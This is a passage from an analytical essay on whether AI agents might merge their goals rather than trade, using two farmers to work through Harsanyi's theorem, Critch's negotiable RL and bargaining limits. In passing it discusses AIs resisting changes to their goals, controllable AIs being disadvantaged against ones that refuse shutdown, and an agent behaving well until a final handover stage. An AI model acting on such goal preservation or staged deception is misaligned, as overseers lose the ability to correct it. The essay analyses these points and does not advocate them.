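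Dai draws the opposite conclusion in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, also from 2019. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai answers that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect anyone. This follows only if merging is easier than using laws. AIs might still keep something like law if contracts between open and verifiable agents took almost no effort.

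He also sees a difficulty for AIs that let humans shut them down or change how they work. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that refuses human control, because the two could not agree on whether their successor should have an off switch. If merging makes agents much more competitive, the controllable AI would be at a disadvantage.

### Why different goals limit honest talk

A fine for broken promises works only if someone can tell that a promise was broken. Ines can see whether Tomas has cleared her channel, but she may not be able to see how dry his soil is. If the contract gives him more water in a dry week, he has a reason to exaggerate. Dai's list of trading costs includes opportunities the parties miss because of such hidden information.

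Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much one party can credibly tell another when their goals differ. Suppose the dryness of the orchard, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only Tomas knows it. Ines wants to open the gate by the fraction *t*, so *t* = 0.3 means a gate 30% open. Tomas wants it open by *t* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual opening and the one they want. Sending a message doesn't itself add to either person's loss, and Ines can't check what Tomas says.

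Suppose *b* is 1/20. If Ines believed whatever number Tomas gave her, he would report 0.35 when the truth was 0.30. She knows this and would subtract 0.05, so he would add more, and soon she would learn nothing from exact reports. Vague reports can still be useful. If the only choices are "fine", "dry" and "parched", Tomas can't exaggerate slightly, and moving up a whole category would often bring more water than even he wants.

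Crawford and Sobel proved that *N* distinct messages can be credible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

With *b* = 1/20, three messages give 2 × 1/20 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, which passes, but four give 1.2, which fails. Tomas can therefore send at most three different messages that Ines has reason to believe. In the three-message case, "fine" covers dryness up to about 0.13, "dry" runs from there to 0.47, and "parched" covers everything above. Ines opens the gate to the middle of the reported range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At the first border, Tomas wants an opening of about 0.18, halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so he gains nothing from either lie. The ranges get wider towards the dry end, so his reports are least precise there.

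With *b* = 1/4, even two messages give 2 × 1/4 × 2 × 1 = 1, which is not less than 1. That leaves only one message, which the man would give in every weather, so Ines would learn nothing from his call and would leave the gate half open.

A better communication channel would not help, because the limit comes from the difference in the agents' goals. A choice among three possible messages conveys less than two bits, however much the channel could transmit.

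Tomas suffers from this too. With the smaller bias and three messages, Ines loses about 0.016 on average and he loses about 0.018. If he could bind himself to tell the exact truth, her average loss would fall to zero and his to 0.0025. A merged agent that knew the dryness and gave both farmers' wishes equal weight would open the gate by *t* + *b*/2, halfway between what they want, and each would lose 0.0006. With the larger bias, Ines loses 0.083 and Tomas loses 0.146 if they stay separate, and each loses 0.016 if they merge.

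This supports Dai's premise about hidden information better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, because fines can't deter lies that nobody can detect. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* applies the same idea to whole economies. It argues that prices exist because information about preferences and production is scattered and hidden, and that currency exists because people can't directly verify and compare utility functions. AI minds that could merge might not need prices or currency.

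However, the limit holds only for claims that the listener can't check. If Ines could read a probe in the orchard from her kitchen, the limit would disappear, even though the two of them would still have different goals. They could then write the halfway rule into a contract and lose as little as a merged agent would. Merging has an advantage when no probe can reach the hidden facts. Agents' own goals may be among those facts, but two agents would have to describe their goals to each other before they could merge.

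### Goals that outlast the agents who had them

In Dai's merger, the two original AIs give everything to their successor and have no further role. A person would normally consider that a serious loss, but Bostrom gives a reason why a software agent might not.

Almost any agent with a goal that extends into the future has some reason to survive, since surviving lets it work towards that goal. But it may value survival only as a means. Bostrom argues that keeping its final goals unchanged is in a sense more fundamental than surviving, because an agent that loses its present goal will no longer work towards it. People tend to feel that survival is more fundamental because staying alive is usually one of their final goals.

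It could also be hard to say what counts as survival for agents that are software. Advanced programs might switch bodies, copy themselves exactly, swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities. Bostrom imagines a population that works more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons. He suggests that for some purposes it might be better to tell agents apart by their final goals. He calls agents defined this way teleological threads, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or purpose. A thread can run through many bodies, and it continues as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. If Tomas cared only about how much fruit the valley produced, he would gladly leave the orchard to a stranger who could grow more.

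But Dai's merged AI pursues an average of the two original goals, and Bostrom's reasoning gives an agent grounds to resist changes to its final goals. An agent would have to judge a merger by its present goal, and accept only if it expected to get more of what it already wanted. In the farmers' dilemma, Tomas's income counts for only half of what the merged agent cares about, yet he ends up with 3 instead of 1. If he could get 3 through a contract, he would gain nothing by merging.

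Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses Bostrom's threads to question whether there are sharp boundaries between agents. One of his examples is Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense never cares in advance about pain on a future Tuesday, though she minds it as much as anyone once the day comes. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day arrives, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen thinks such deep conflict is evidence of more than one agent in the same body.

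Petersen also applies the idea across bodies. If an AI can copy itself at will, there may be no fact about whether the program that finishes a job is the same one that planned it. Petersen argues that such an AI would see no real difference between a future self that achieves its goals and a separate descendant that does so, and he calls both "successors". It would also see itself as the successor of the people who built it. If its goal was vague, it would have to work out the details partly from what they had wanted, and then from the goals of other people, since different people's goals are not sharply separate either. He thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just this process of reconciling everyone's goals into one coherent set.

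Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical in this way at about 30%. If he is right, some agents would treat each other's goals as partly their own before making any bargain. But his argument depends on agents still having to work out their goals, and he accepts that it could fail for a machine given a simple, exact goal in advance. Dai's AIs have utility functions definite enough to average, so they can tell their goals apart and would still need a reason to merge.

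### Games in which the number of players can change

Ordinary game theory fixes the players before the game begins, which makes moves that reduce their number awkward to describe. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single mass of living material with many nuclei. When the mould stretches towards food, an experimenter can cut off the leading few millimetres, making that piece a separate individual. The piece can then eat the food alone and get more nourishment for its size, or go back and rejoin the mass first. If it rejoins, it ceases to exist as a separate player, and the payoffs that guided its decision no longer apply to anyone.

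According to the same paper, the mathematics for systems that add and remove selves as they run does not yet exist. Dai's argument avoids the problem by scoring the merger with the utility functions the two AIs had before it. That works for a goal that somebody else can achieve, such as more fruit in the valley, but less well for the goal that this particular piece of mould should eat.

Lakshwin Shreesha, Michael Levin and two colleagues studied the problem with a computer simulation in *Extending Iterated, Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma to Understand Multicellularity* (2025). The computer scientist Seth Chaiken explains the rules in *Surveying Michael Levin's Latent Platonic Spaces* (2025). The players start as cells on a grid, and random pairs of neighbours play against each other. Besides cooperating or defecting, a player can choose to merge or split, and the researchers extended the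 payoff table to cover these moves. When two players merge, one new player takes over the area of both, with a memory and a strategy derived from theirs. Splitting undoes the most recent merger. From time to time, the simulation picks a player whose average payoff is lower than all its neighbours' and replaces its memory and strategy with those of the most successful neighbour.

Patterns like those in developing tissue appeared on the grid. Long periods of slow change alternated with short, rapid bursts. Small players often ended up surrounding larger ones like a skin, although the researchers had rewarded only long-run cooperation and had not programmed any such shape. The outcome also depended on memory size, and the simulation converged when this was above one and no more than four. Chaiken describes the end state in one place as a single cell type and in another as a single merged player.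 The difference matters because a tissue of identical cells still contains many players, while one merged player would be a small singleton.

On either reading, players that cannot foresee the consequences of a merger can still come to merge when it benefits them. How often it benefits them depends on the payoffs the researchers assigned to merging and splitting, just as Dai's conclusion depends on what drawbacks merging would have for real agents.

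Cells can also do well by staying together without becoming one player. *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles* models groups of cells that grow and then break up. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating cell accepts a loss to give others a larger benefit. The best life cycles never pass through a single-celled stage, such as one in which a group breaks into pieces of three, two and two cells. This holds however often cooperators turn into defectors. A group with even one cooperator shares some benefit among its members, so a cell gains by staying in a group. The defectors keep defecting, and no cell gives up its own strategy to a common decision-maker.

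## What would a merged agent want?

Cells in a group keep their own strategies, but Wei Dai's two AIs would hand everything to a successor that pursues a weighted average of their utility functions. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under a few conditions, a group that acts as one rational agent must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Those conditions rule out other compromises that Ines and Tomas might prefer, such as an agent that always helps whichever of them is worse off, or one that serves them in alternate years.

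### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi was writing about ethics, specifically how to rank outcomes for a whole society. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people and some fruit, but the proof works equally well for two farmers and their harvests.

The two farmers and the merged agent must each satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They can compare any two prospects (sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities), and their rankings never run in a circle. If they prefer one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both doesn't reverse the preference (the independence axiom). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

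A further condition, ex-ante Pareto, links the merged agent's preferences to the farmers'. If one prospect is at least as good as another for both farmers, the merged agent must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better for one of them. The farmers judge the prospects "ex ante", before anyone knows how things will turn out, and they must also agree on the probabilities.

Now compare two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. In the first, heads gives both farmers a good harvest and tails ruins them both. In the second, heads gives only Ines a good harvest and tails gives only Tomas one. Each farmer has an even chance of a good harvest either way, so if they care only about their own harvests, neither minds which lottery they face. By the Pareto condition, the merged agent can't mind either. If it gives the outcome in which both are ruined a utility of 0, then

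½ × U(both) = ½ × U(only Ines) + ½ × U(only Tomas)

So a good harvest for both is worth exactly as much as the two separate cases added together. When only Ines's harvest is at stake, the merged agent has to rank gambles as she does, which makes its utility a fixed multiple of hers. The same holds for Tomas. The merged agent therefore maximises

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the farmers' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are the weights.

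The proof assumes that any harvest for Ines can be combined with any harvest for Tomas, which may be unrealistic for two farms on one river. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless in ethics, because ethicists can consider merely possible situations. Other versions of the theorem don't need the assumption, but they don't determine a unique set of weights.

The two lotteries also show why some people reject the theorem. The first always leaves the farmers equal, while the second always leaves one ruined and the other thriving. Anyone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the first, but the merged agent has to be indifferent. It could favour equality only if equality were already part of Ines's or Tomas's own utility function.

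Real agents will rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the result still holds approximately when they come close. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a fixed amount, its utility function lies within half that amount of a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who cannot always say which of two prospects they prefer, and represents each person by a set of utility functions. It adopts a version of the Pareto principle that still applies when some people reserve judgement. For each way of picking one utility function per person, the group then has a corresponding utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked. Agents with unsettled goals could merge on this basis, but the merged agent might also be undecided.

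### Weights, coins and a dollar

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, which can determine what the merged agent chooses. In a week with a 0.6 chance of dry weather, a shut gate is worth 6.8 to Ines and 2.2 to Tomas, while an open gate is worth 5 to her and 7 to him. If Ines's weight is *w* and Tomas's is 1 − *w*, the merged agent shuts the gate when *w* is above about 0.73.

But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, and if Ines multiplied all her utilities by ten, the threshold would fall to about 0.21. So equal weights are a neutral starting point only if the farmers first agree on a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that the theorem neither assumes nor implies that one person's good is comparable with another's. This matters to anyone who wants to derive utilitarianism from the theorem, but two agents negotiating a merger don't need such comparisons, because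 they can bargain over the policies that different weights would produce.

Suppose Ines and Tomas have a dollar to divide, and each values money linearly, so that every cent is worth as much as the last. If Ines has a weight of 0.51 and Tomas 0.49, each cent moved from him to her raises the weighted sum, so the merged agent gives her the whole dollar. With any unequal weights, the farmer with the larger weight gets everything. With equal weights, all divisions score the same. The merged agent might then split the dollar evenly, but it would have no reason to prefer that split, and it would give the whole dollar to one farmer if doing so saved even a little.

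They can still get an even split in expectation by flipping a coin while they build the merged agent. Heads gives Ines the larger weight and tails gives it to Tomas, so each expects 50 cents, although one will get the dollar and the other nothing. They have to flip before the agent takes over, because once it has a fixed utility function, it can never strictly prefer a coin flip to both possible results and would have no reason to flip. They also need to give up control before the coin lands, since the loser would want to back out.

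*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses a similar method. Its machine can draw a random number at the start, use it to choose a plan, and stick to that plan. The paper also suggests changing the utility functions very slightly to avoid ties. If each farmer valued an amount *x* at *x* − 0.01*x*², equal weights would produce an even split, and the change would lower each farmer's utility by only 0.0025. But weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would still give Ines everything.

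The result is less extreme if the farmers value money by its square root, so that the first few cents matter most. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent chooses Ines's share *x* to maximise

0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

The sum is highest when √x is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times √(1 − x). Ines's share is then 1.5² = 2.25 times Tomas's, so she gets about 69 cents and he gets 31. Equal weights would give them 50 cents each, worth about 0.71 to each farmer. A coin flip for the whole dollar would be worth 0.5 to each.

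The square root in this calculation represents the farmers' aversion to risk, since each would rather have 50 cents for certain than an even chance of a dollar. The merged agent shares the dollar because of that aversion, and the calculation has no term for fairness. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality.

Weights of about 0.6 and 0.4 could arise if one farmer could get more than the other without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If both would get nothing, Nash's rule divides the dollar evenly. If Ines could get 25 cents alone and Tomas nothing, it gives her 71 cents, the same share she would get from a merged agent with weights of 0.61 and 0.39. Other bargaining rules can give different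 weights, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

### When the two sides expect different things

So far the farmers have agreed about the weather. Critch showed that if the two sides have different beliefs, a merged agent with fixed weights can leave each side worse off, judged by its own beliefs.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets a value of 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

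No fixed weights can achieve this. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, gives Alice the whole cake if it is above two thirds, and splits the cake equally if it is between the two. Even at the two borderline weights, where the robot could break ties by colour, either Alice or Bob expects at most 20.

Neither Alice nor Bob cares what colour the cake is. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect either bettor's plans, but whoever holds the money needs it to know whom to pay.

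Critch's theorem covers machines that make many observations and decisions in sequence. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after anything the machine might observe. It is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ for which, at every step, the machine picks the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁(o) is the probability the first party's beliefs assigned to the observations so far, and E₁[U₁] is the utility the first party would now expect from the action. The other two terms are the same quantities for the second party.

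The probabilities appear because the parties judge the policy before the machine starts. If Ines thinks a dry spring is likely, the plan for a dry spring adds a lot to her expected utility. Tomas thinks a dry spring is unlikely, so he gives up little by letting that plan favor her, and he can ask for more in a wet spring.

The merged agent must therefore judge what is good for Tomas using Tomas's beliefs, and what is good for Ines using Ines's. It must also shift weight towards whoever predicted its observations better. Suppose the weights start out equal, Ines gave a dry April a probability of 0.9, Tomas gave it 0.3, and April is dry.

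Ines: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Tomas: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Dividing each by the total of 0.60 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Another observation with the same two probabilities would change them to 0.9 and 0.1. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each farmer's goals count as well as whose forecast looks better.

The shift greatly changes how the dollar is divided. If each farmer's utility is the square root of the money received, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 after a dry April give Ines 90 cents. After a wet April, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875, and she gets 2 cents. Before April, Ines expects a utility of 0.87 and Tomas expects 0.79. Both prefer this to an even split, which would give each a utility of 0.71.

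But the two forecasts can't both be right. If the true chance of a dry April is 0.6, halfway between them, Ines's utility will average 0.63 and Tomas's 0.59, so both would have done better by splitting the dollar evenly. The policy is Pareto optimal only according to the beliefs they held when they agreed to it. They could agree in advance to forgo gains that exist only because their forecasts differ and give the merged agent one averaged forecast with fixed weights, but they would then be turning down a bet they both wanted to make.

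Critch doesn't recommend his formula as it stands. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, he described how a party with badly mistaken beliefs would lose a small bet at every step the machine takes, until that party's values hardly counted. He sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their own beliefs attracts more of them to a joint machine, but some will join only because they are wrong about what it will do.

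The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Tomas suspected that Ines had seen the upper spring running low, he would want to revise his forecast before agreeing. Critch suggests that he might even give up some weight in exchange for what she knows. AIs that pooled all their information could still disagree if they had started from different assumptions. If their beliefs became identical, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

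Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows this rule. It moves on a grid representing a frozen lake. One of its two owners wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move fails with probability 0.2.

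The researchers first ran the agent on ice that wasn't slippery. It headed for goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. The first owner was certain all eight moves would succeed, while the second gave this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. If the weights had started equal, they would have been about 0.86 and 0.14 by then.

On slippery ice, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and could never recover, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Any party to such a merger risks the same permanent loss if it is certain of anything.

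Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position the agent reached to estimate what the losing owner would expect there. When the ice wasn't slippery, the second owner stayed hopeful until the agent turned, then expected much less. The researchers note that a losing party might be tempted to end the cooperation at such a moment. The rule worked as the theorem requires in this one small world. But one owner's beliefs were exactly right in both runs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both owners are wrong.

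### Do both original goals survive?

The merged agent's formula includes both utility functions, but one party may still get nothing. Critch points out that a machine serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal, with weights of 1 and 0. When both utilities are linear in dollars, Tomas gets nothing even with a weight of 0.49.

A more useful test is whether each agent could expect to get more of what it wanted by merging than by staying separate. The coin flip passes if both farmers would otherwise have got nothing, since each expects 50 cents. An agent that cared only about its goal, like those Bostrom describes, could accept such a deal even though it would cease to exist. Critch's theorem doesn't ensure that a merger passes the test. The same weights can sometimes fit several outcomes, some of them worse for one party than no deal, so Critch lists how to keep both parties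 better off than without a deal as an open problem.

Passing the test at the start may not be enough if something happens that nobody foresaw. Suppose a company offers to buy the whole valley for a reservoir. If Tomas's utility function covered every possible future, the merged agent could look up how much he would have minded, but real goals are seldom that complete. The combined function may not even show that there were once two farmers, because an agent that gives equal weight to income from rice and fruit behaves exactly like one that only wanted the valley's total income from the start.

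Goals can also stop making sense as an agent learns more. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer who mainly wants his soul to go to heaven, then concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. He could drop the goal, or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. If he kept it unchanged, he would have to base his actions on ever more convoluted guesses about what would be best if God existed after all. A merged agent that found that the concepts in Tomas's goal no longer made sense would have to adapt the goal too, and Tomas would have no say in how it did so.

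### An agent that remains a coalition

Ngo's alternative is an agent whose goals keep bargaining with each other. He treats each goal as a subagent, a part that understands its situation and looks after its own interests. The agent as a whole also wants to make its goals more systematic, and must negotiate with them over how to change them. Outside pressures can strengthen one goal's bargaining position but don't control the outcome.

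In such an agent, an unsophisticated goal could keep its influence for a long time if that influence is secured early. Ngo notes that his childhood goals still have some effect on what he does. His political example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against the advantages of central power ever since.

He objects that a weighted sum cannot respect each side's interests separately. Ines and Tomas might want their merged agent to value fairness between them, but if neither utility function contains fairness, no choice of weights will add it. He draws on Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who rejects the independence axiom because he thinks a rational agent should be able to commit itself to values such as fairness. Harsanyi's proof requires that axiom.

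Ngo would have the parties bargain over a procedure for making decisions, preferably one that each side does best by following. The classic example is "I cut, you choose". Suppose Ines values the week's night-time water at 6 and the daytime water at 4, while Tomas values them at 3 and 7. If Ines cuts without knowing his preferences, she can guarantee herself 5 by putting half the nights and half the days in each share. Tomas then gets 5 too. An agent maximising the sum of their utilities would give her all the nights and him all the days, worth 6 to her and 7 to him. The procedure protects Ines without anyone else having to know what Tomas wants, but it can leave both of them with less than they could have had.

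Ngo suggests that a larger coalition use prediction markets to settle what to believe, auctions to decide whose plan to carry out, and votes to settle values. He thinks Critch's theorem supports his proposal, since parties who stake their influence on their forecasts already behave like traders in a prediction market.

Readers who replied to Ngo defended the weighted sum. One argued that the linear case is less troubling than it looks, because an agent that really valued cake linearly would happily accept a gamble. Suppose either Alice or Bob will turn out to be cheaper to supply, with equal chances, and that giving the cheaper one 2.2 cakes would cost the same as giving each of them one. A merged agent that always supplies the cheaper one gives each of them an expected 1.1 cakes. Ngo accepted the point but thought the approach quickly fails once bargaining is less than ideal.

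Another reader argued more generally that two AIs should never settle for a merger if another would be better for both. Apart from coin flips to break ties, the mergers that pass this test maximise some weighted sum of the two AIs' utilities. Ngo replied that agents may not be able to build every kind of successor. If Ines and Tomas each keep control of some decisions, they will sometimes work against each other, which is wasteful. They could avoid the waste by putting Ines in charge and asking her to take account of Tomas's wishes, but he would have to trust her to keep doing so, and he might reasonably prefer the waste.

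The disagreement is largely about which mergers are possible. If two agents can write down their goals and build the successor together, the argument for a weighted sum is strong. Ngo doubts that this would help neural networks, whose goals are not explicit. For them, a coalition may be the best option.

Easy merging might also reward agents for having simple goals. One reader feared that humans, or AIs that share human values, might rush to turn themselves into utility maximisers to join a winning coalition, before they understood what they really wanted. Ngo thinks merging is easy for agents whose goals others can readily understand, and that these goals needn't take the form of a utility function. He hopes agents will coordinate to limit the pressure to simplify their goals, since few of them want to do so.

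Ngo's proposal has gaps of its own, and he calls it speculative and vague. It is unclear what would make the parts of an agent keep their agreements, especially if the agent later learns more and finds an old promise foolish and burdensome. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. He also worries that giving many subagents a say in every decision could make a coalition increasingly dysfunctional, as sometimes happens in large organisations. A coalition also has less rational unity than an agent with a single utility function, so some of the bargaining that the merger was supposed to end would continue inside it.

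### Giving some weight to each other

Ines and Tomas could also merge their goals in part and remain two agents. People already do something like this with friends and relatives, whose interests count for something in their own decisions. If *a* is the weight that each farmer gives to the other's utility, then

V₁ = U₁ + aU₂

V₂ = U₂ + aU₁

At *a* = 0, the two are ordinary separate agents. At *a* = 1, they want exactly the same thing but are still two decision-makers.

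The Prisoner's Dilemma over the gate and the silt remains if the farmers care only a little about each other. They earn 3 each if both keep their promises and 1 each if both break them. If only one breaks a promise, that farmer earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose Ines gives Tomas's earnings a weight of *a* relative to her own. If Tomas keeps his promise, Ines gets 3 + 3*a* from keeping hers and 5 from breaking it, so she keeps it only if *a* is above two thirds. If he breaks his, she gets 5*a* from keeping hers and 1 + *a* from breaking it, so she keeps it if *a* is above one quarter.

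Between those two values, each farmer does best by doing the opposite of the other. At *a* = 0.5, Ines would break her promise if Tomas kept his, and keep it if he broke his. The dilemma has become a contest in which each wants the other to be the generous one. When *a* is above two thirds, both keep their promises without a court or a fine.

Partial merging also makes honest talk easier. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the gap between the openings that Tomas and Ines want limits how many messages she can believe. When each gives the other's losses a weight of *a*, the gap is multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*), which is one third at *a* = 0.5. With the original gap of 1/20, this raises the number of credible messages from three to five. With a gap of 1/4, the number rises from one to two, so Tomas can at least tell her whether his trees are on the dry side.

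Such a merger can overlap with others. Ines can give some weight to Tomas and some to her sister, even if those two don't care about each other. But the two people in a merger have to care about each other. Suppose Ines gives Tomas's income a weight of 0.7 and he gives hers none. He does best by breaking his promise whatever she does. Keeping her promise is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to her, and breaking it is worth 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so she opens the gate for him, though her own channel stays full of silt and she earns nothing.

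## What would keep agents separate?

If Ines gives weight to Tomas's income and he gives none to hers, he benefits from her concern, so he has a reason to pretend to care about her income too. A full merger creates the same temptation to deceive, because the farmers have to agree on how much each one's goals will count before they can hand the valley to one agent, and each knows things the other would need to judge the offer.

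### Agreeing to merge is itself a bargain

When the farmers divided a dollar by Nash's bargaining rule, Ines's share rose from 50 cents to 71 because she could get 25 cents alone. So if she could really get nothing alone, falsely claiming she could get 25 cents would earn her an extra 21. Tomas has the same reason to exaggerate. If each insists they could get 60 cents alone, no division satisfies both claims, and a merger that would have helped them both falls through.

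Some lies about goals would hurt the liar. If Tomas claimed to want pears when he wanted apples, the merged agent would grow pears. But he could safely exaggerate how badly he wanted apples, or keep some land out of the deal. An AI could likewise hold back a few computers and a copy of itself that still pursued the old goal.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome private information, even in the sale of a single object. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

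- One seller owns an object that nobody can divide, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the probabilities of what it is worth to the other.
- The two values are independent. Each can fall anywhere within its own range, and the ranges overlap.
- Both parties are risk neutral, and an extra euro is worth the same to them however much they have.
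- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.
- Either party can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose by it.

No procedure can then guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The proof covers every possible set of rules, because a broker could reproduce the result of any bargaining game by asking both parties for their true values and making the moves they would have made. It is therefore enough to show that no such broker can succeed.

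Suppose Ines owns a spare pump, and its value to each farmer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 euros. Each writes down a price. If Tomas's price is higher, he buys the pump at the average of the two. In equilibrium, Ines asks for two thirds of her value plus 250 euros, and Tomas offers two thirds of his value plus 83 euros. If the pump is worth 500 euros to her and 700 to him, she asks for 583 and he offers 550, so they don't trade, even though the pump is worth 200 euros more to him than to her.

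The farmers trade only when the pump is worth at least 250 euros more to Tomas than to Ines. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average in this case. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so the farmers still get 84% of the possible gains. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 167 euros per attempted deal, which is as much as the farmers would gain on average from those sales per attempted deal.

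The theorem is about sales, like that of the pump, so it doesn't apply directly to a merger. But the farmers would be bargaining over control of the valley with the same kind of private knowledge, and that bargaining could fail in the same way.

The best reply is that the theorem is a problem for trade too. Because neither farmer knows what the pump is worth to the other, they lose about 26 euros on average per attempted deal, and agents that stay separate can lose a similar amount with each new deal. Agents that merge need only one such negotiation, and it may be easy if merging is as valuable as Dai suggests. For example, if everyone knew that the pump was worth less than 400 euros to Ines and more than 600 to Tomas, the ranges would not overlap, and a fixed price of 500 would always work.

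The other conditions can fail as well. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. This holds for realistic levels of risk aversion, even when the parties have substantial private information. An earlier version of the paper lists other circumstances that allow efficient trade, including a large number of buyers and sellers, or a neutral third party who can cover a shortfall. There would be no third party once only two groups remained, which is also where Dai thinks merging might stop.

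### Checking before handing over

To verify a merger, the parties have to show each other their assets, their goals and perhaps their code before the deal is final. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general problem that people often need to share private information to coordinate but cannot credibly promise not to exploit it afterwards. A confidentiality agreement helps only if someone monitors compliance and goes to court over breaches. If Ines shows Tomas how she would fight him for the river and the talks then collapse, he will still know her plan.

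Digital inspectors might be able to report a treaty violation without taking any secrets home. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines two states that distrust each other and enforce a treaty with joint teams of digital minds, some copied from each side. These inspectors run inside a program that everyone can read. They can send only short, public messages, and their operators regularly return them to an earlier saved state.

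Two AIs could use such a team to inspect each other before merging and to check their successor afterward. But Shulman's teams enforce agreements between parties that remain separate, so the AIs could use one instead of merging.

A merger also makes mistakes harder to correct. Tomas can refuse to renew a water contract if he discovers a flaw in it, but if he discovers that the merged agent misunderstood his goal, he has already given it the orchard. The parties could transfer their assets in stages, but an agent that knew about the stages might behave well until the last one.

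### Are two AIs that can talk already one?

Better communication makes both bargaining and merging easier, and it can make promises more useful. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional promise to cooperate can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an unconditional one doesn't. If Ines commits to opening the gate whatever Tomas does, he does best by leaving the silt where it is, but if she commits to opening it only if he digs, he does best by digging. Conditional commitments are usually harder to make, probably because the agent must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

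Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without merging, even when their owners have different goals. Suppose each farmer sends a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The system can prove this if-then claim, so it can also prove the statement, and both programs cooperate if they search for long enough.

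In a forum exchange about merging AIs, one participant claimed that two AIs able to communicate are already indistinguishable from a single AI with a combined goal, so there is no meaningful way to count AIs. The argument was that whatever strategy the pair would choose together, some possible single AI would choose it too. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and they would agree to build a joint successor. A single AI with an awkward mixture of both goals would make the same choice by rebuilding itself with a tidier goal.

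One machine could always reproduce the pair's behaviour by running both programs, but it need not behave as if it had a combined goal. In the farmers' dilemma, two selfish agents who meet once can talk for as long as they like and still break their promises, earning 1 each. An agent that gave any positive weight to both incomes would never choose this over 3 each.

The claim works better for agents that can reach and enforce every deal that would benefit them both. While the arrangement lasts, an outsider might not be able to tell them from a single agent. The difference would appear if a neighbouring valley offered Tomas better terms, because he could leave when his contract ended. If he had merged, there would no longer be a separate agent who could leave.

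### Copies that share a goal

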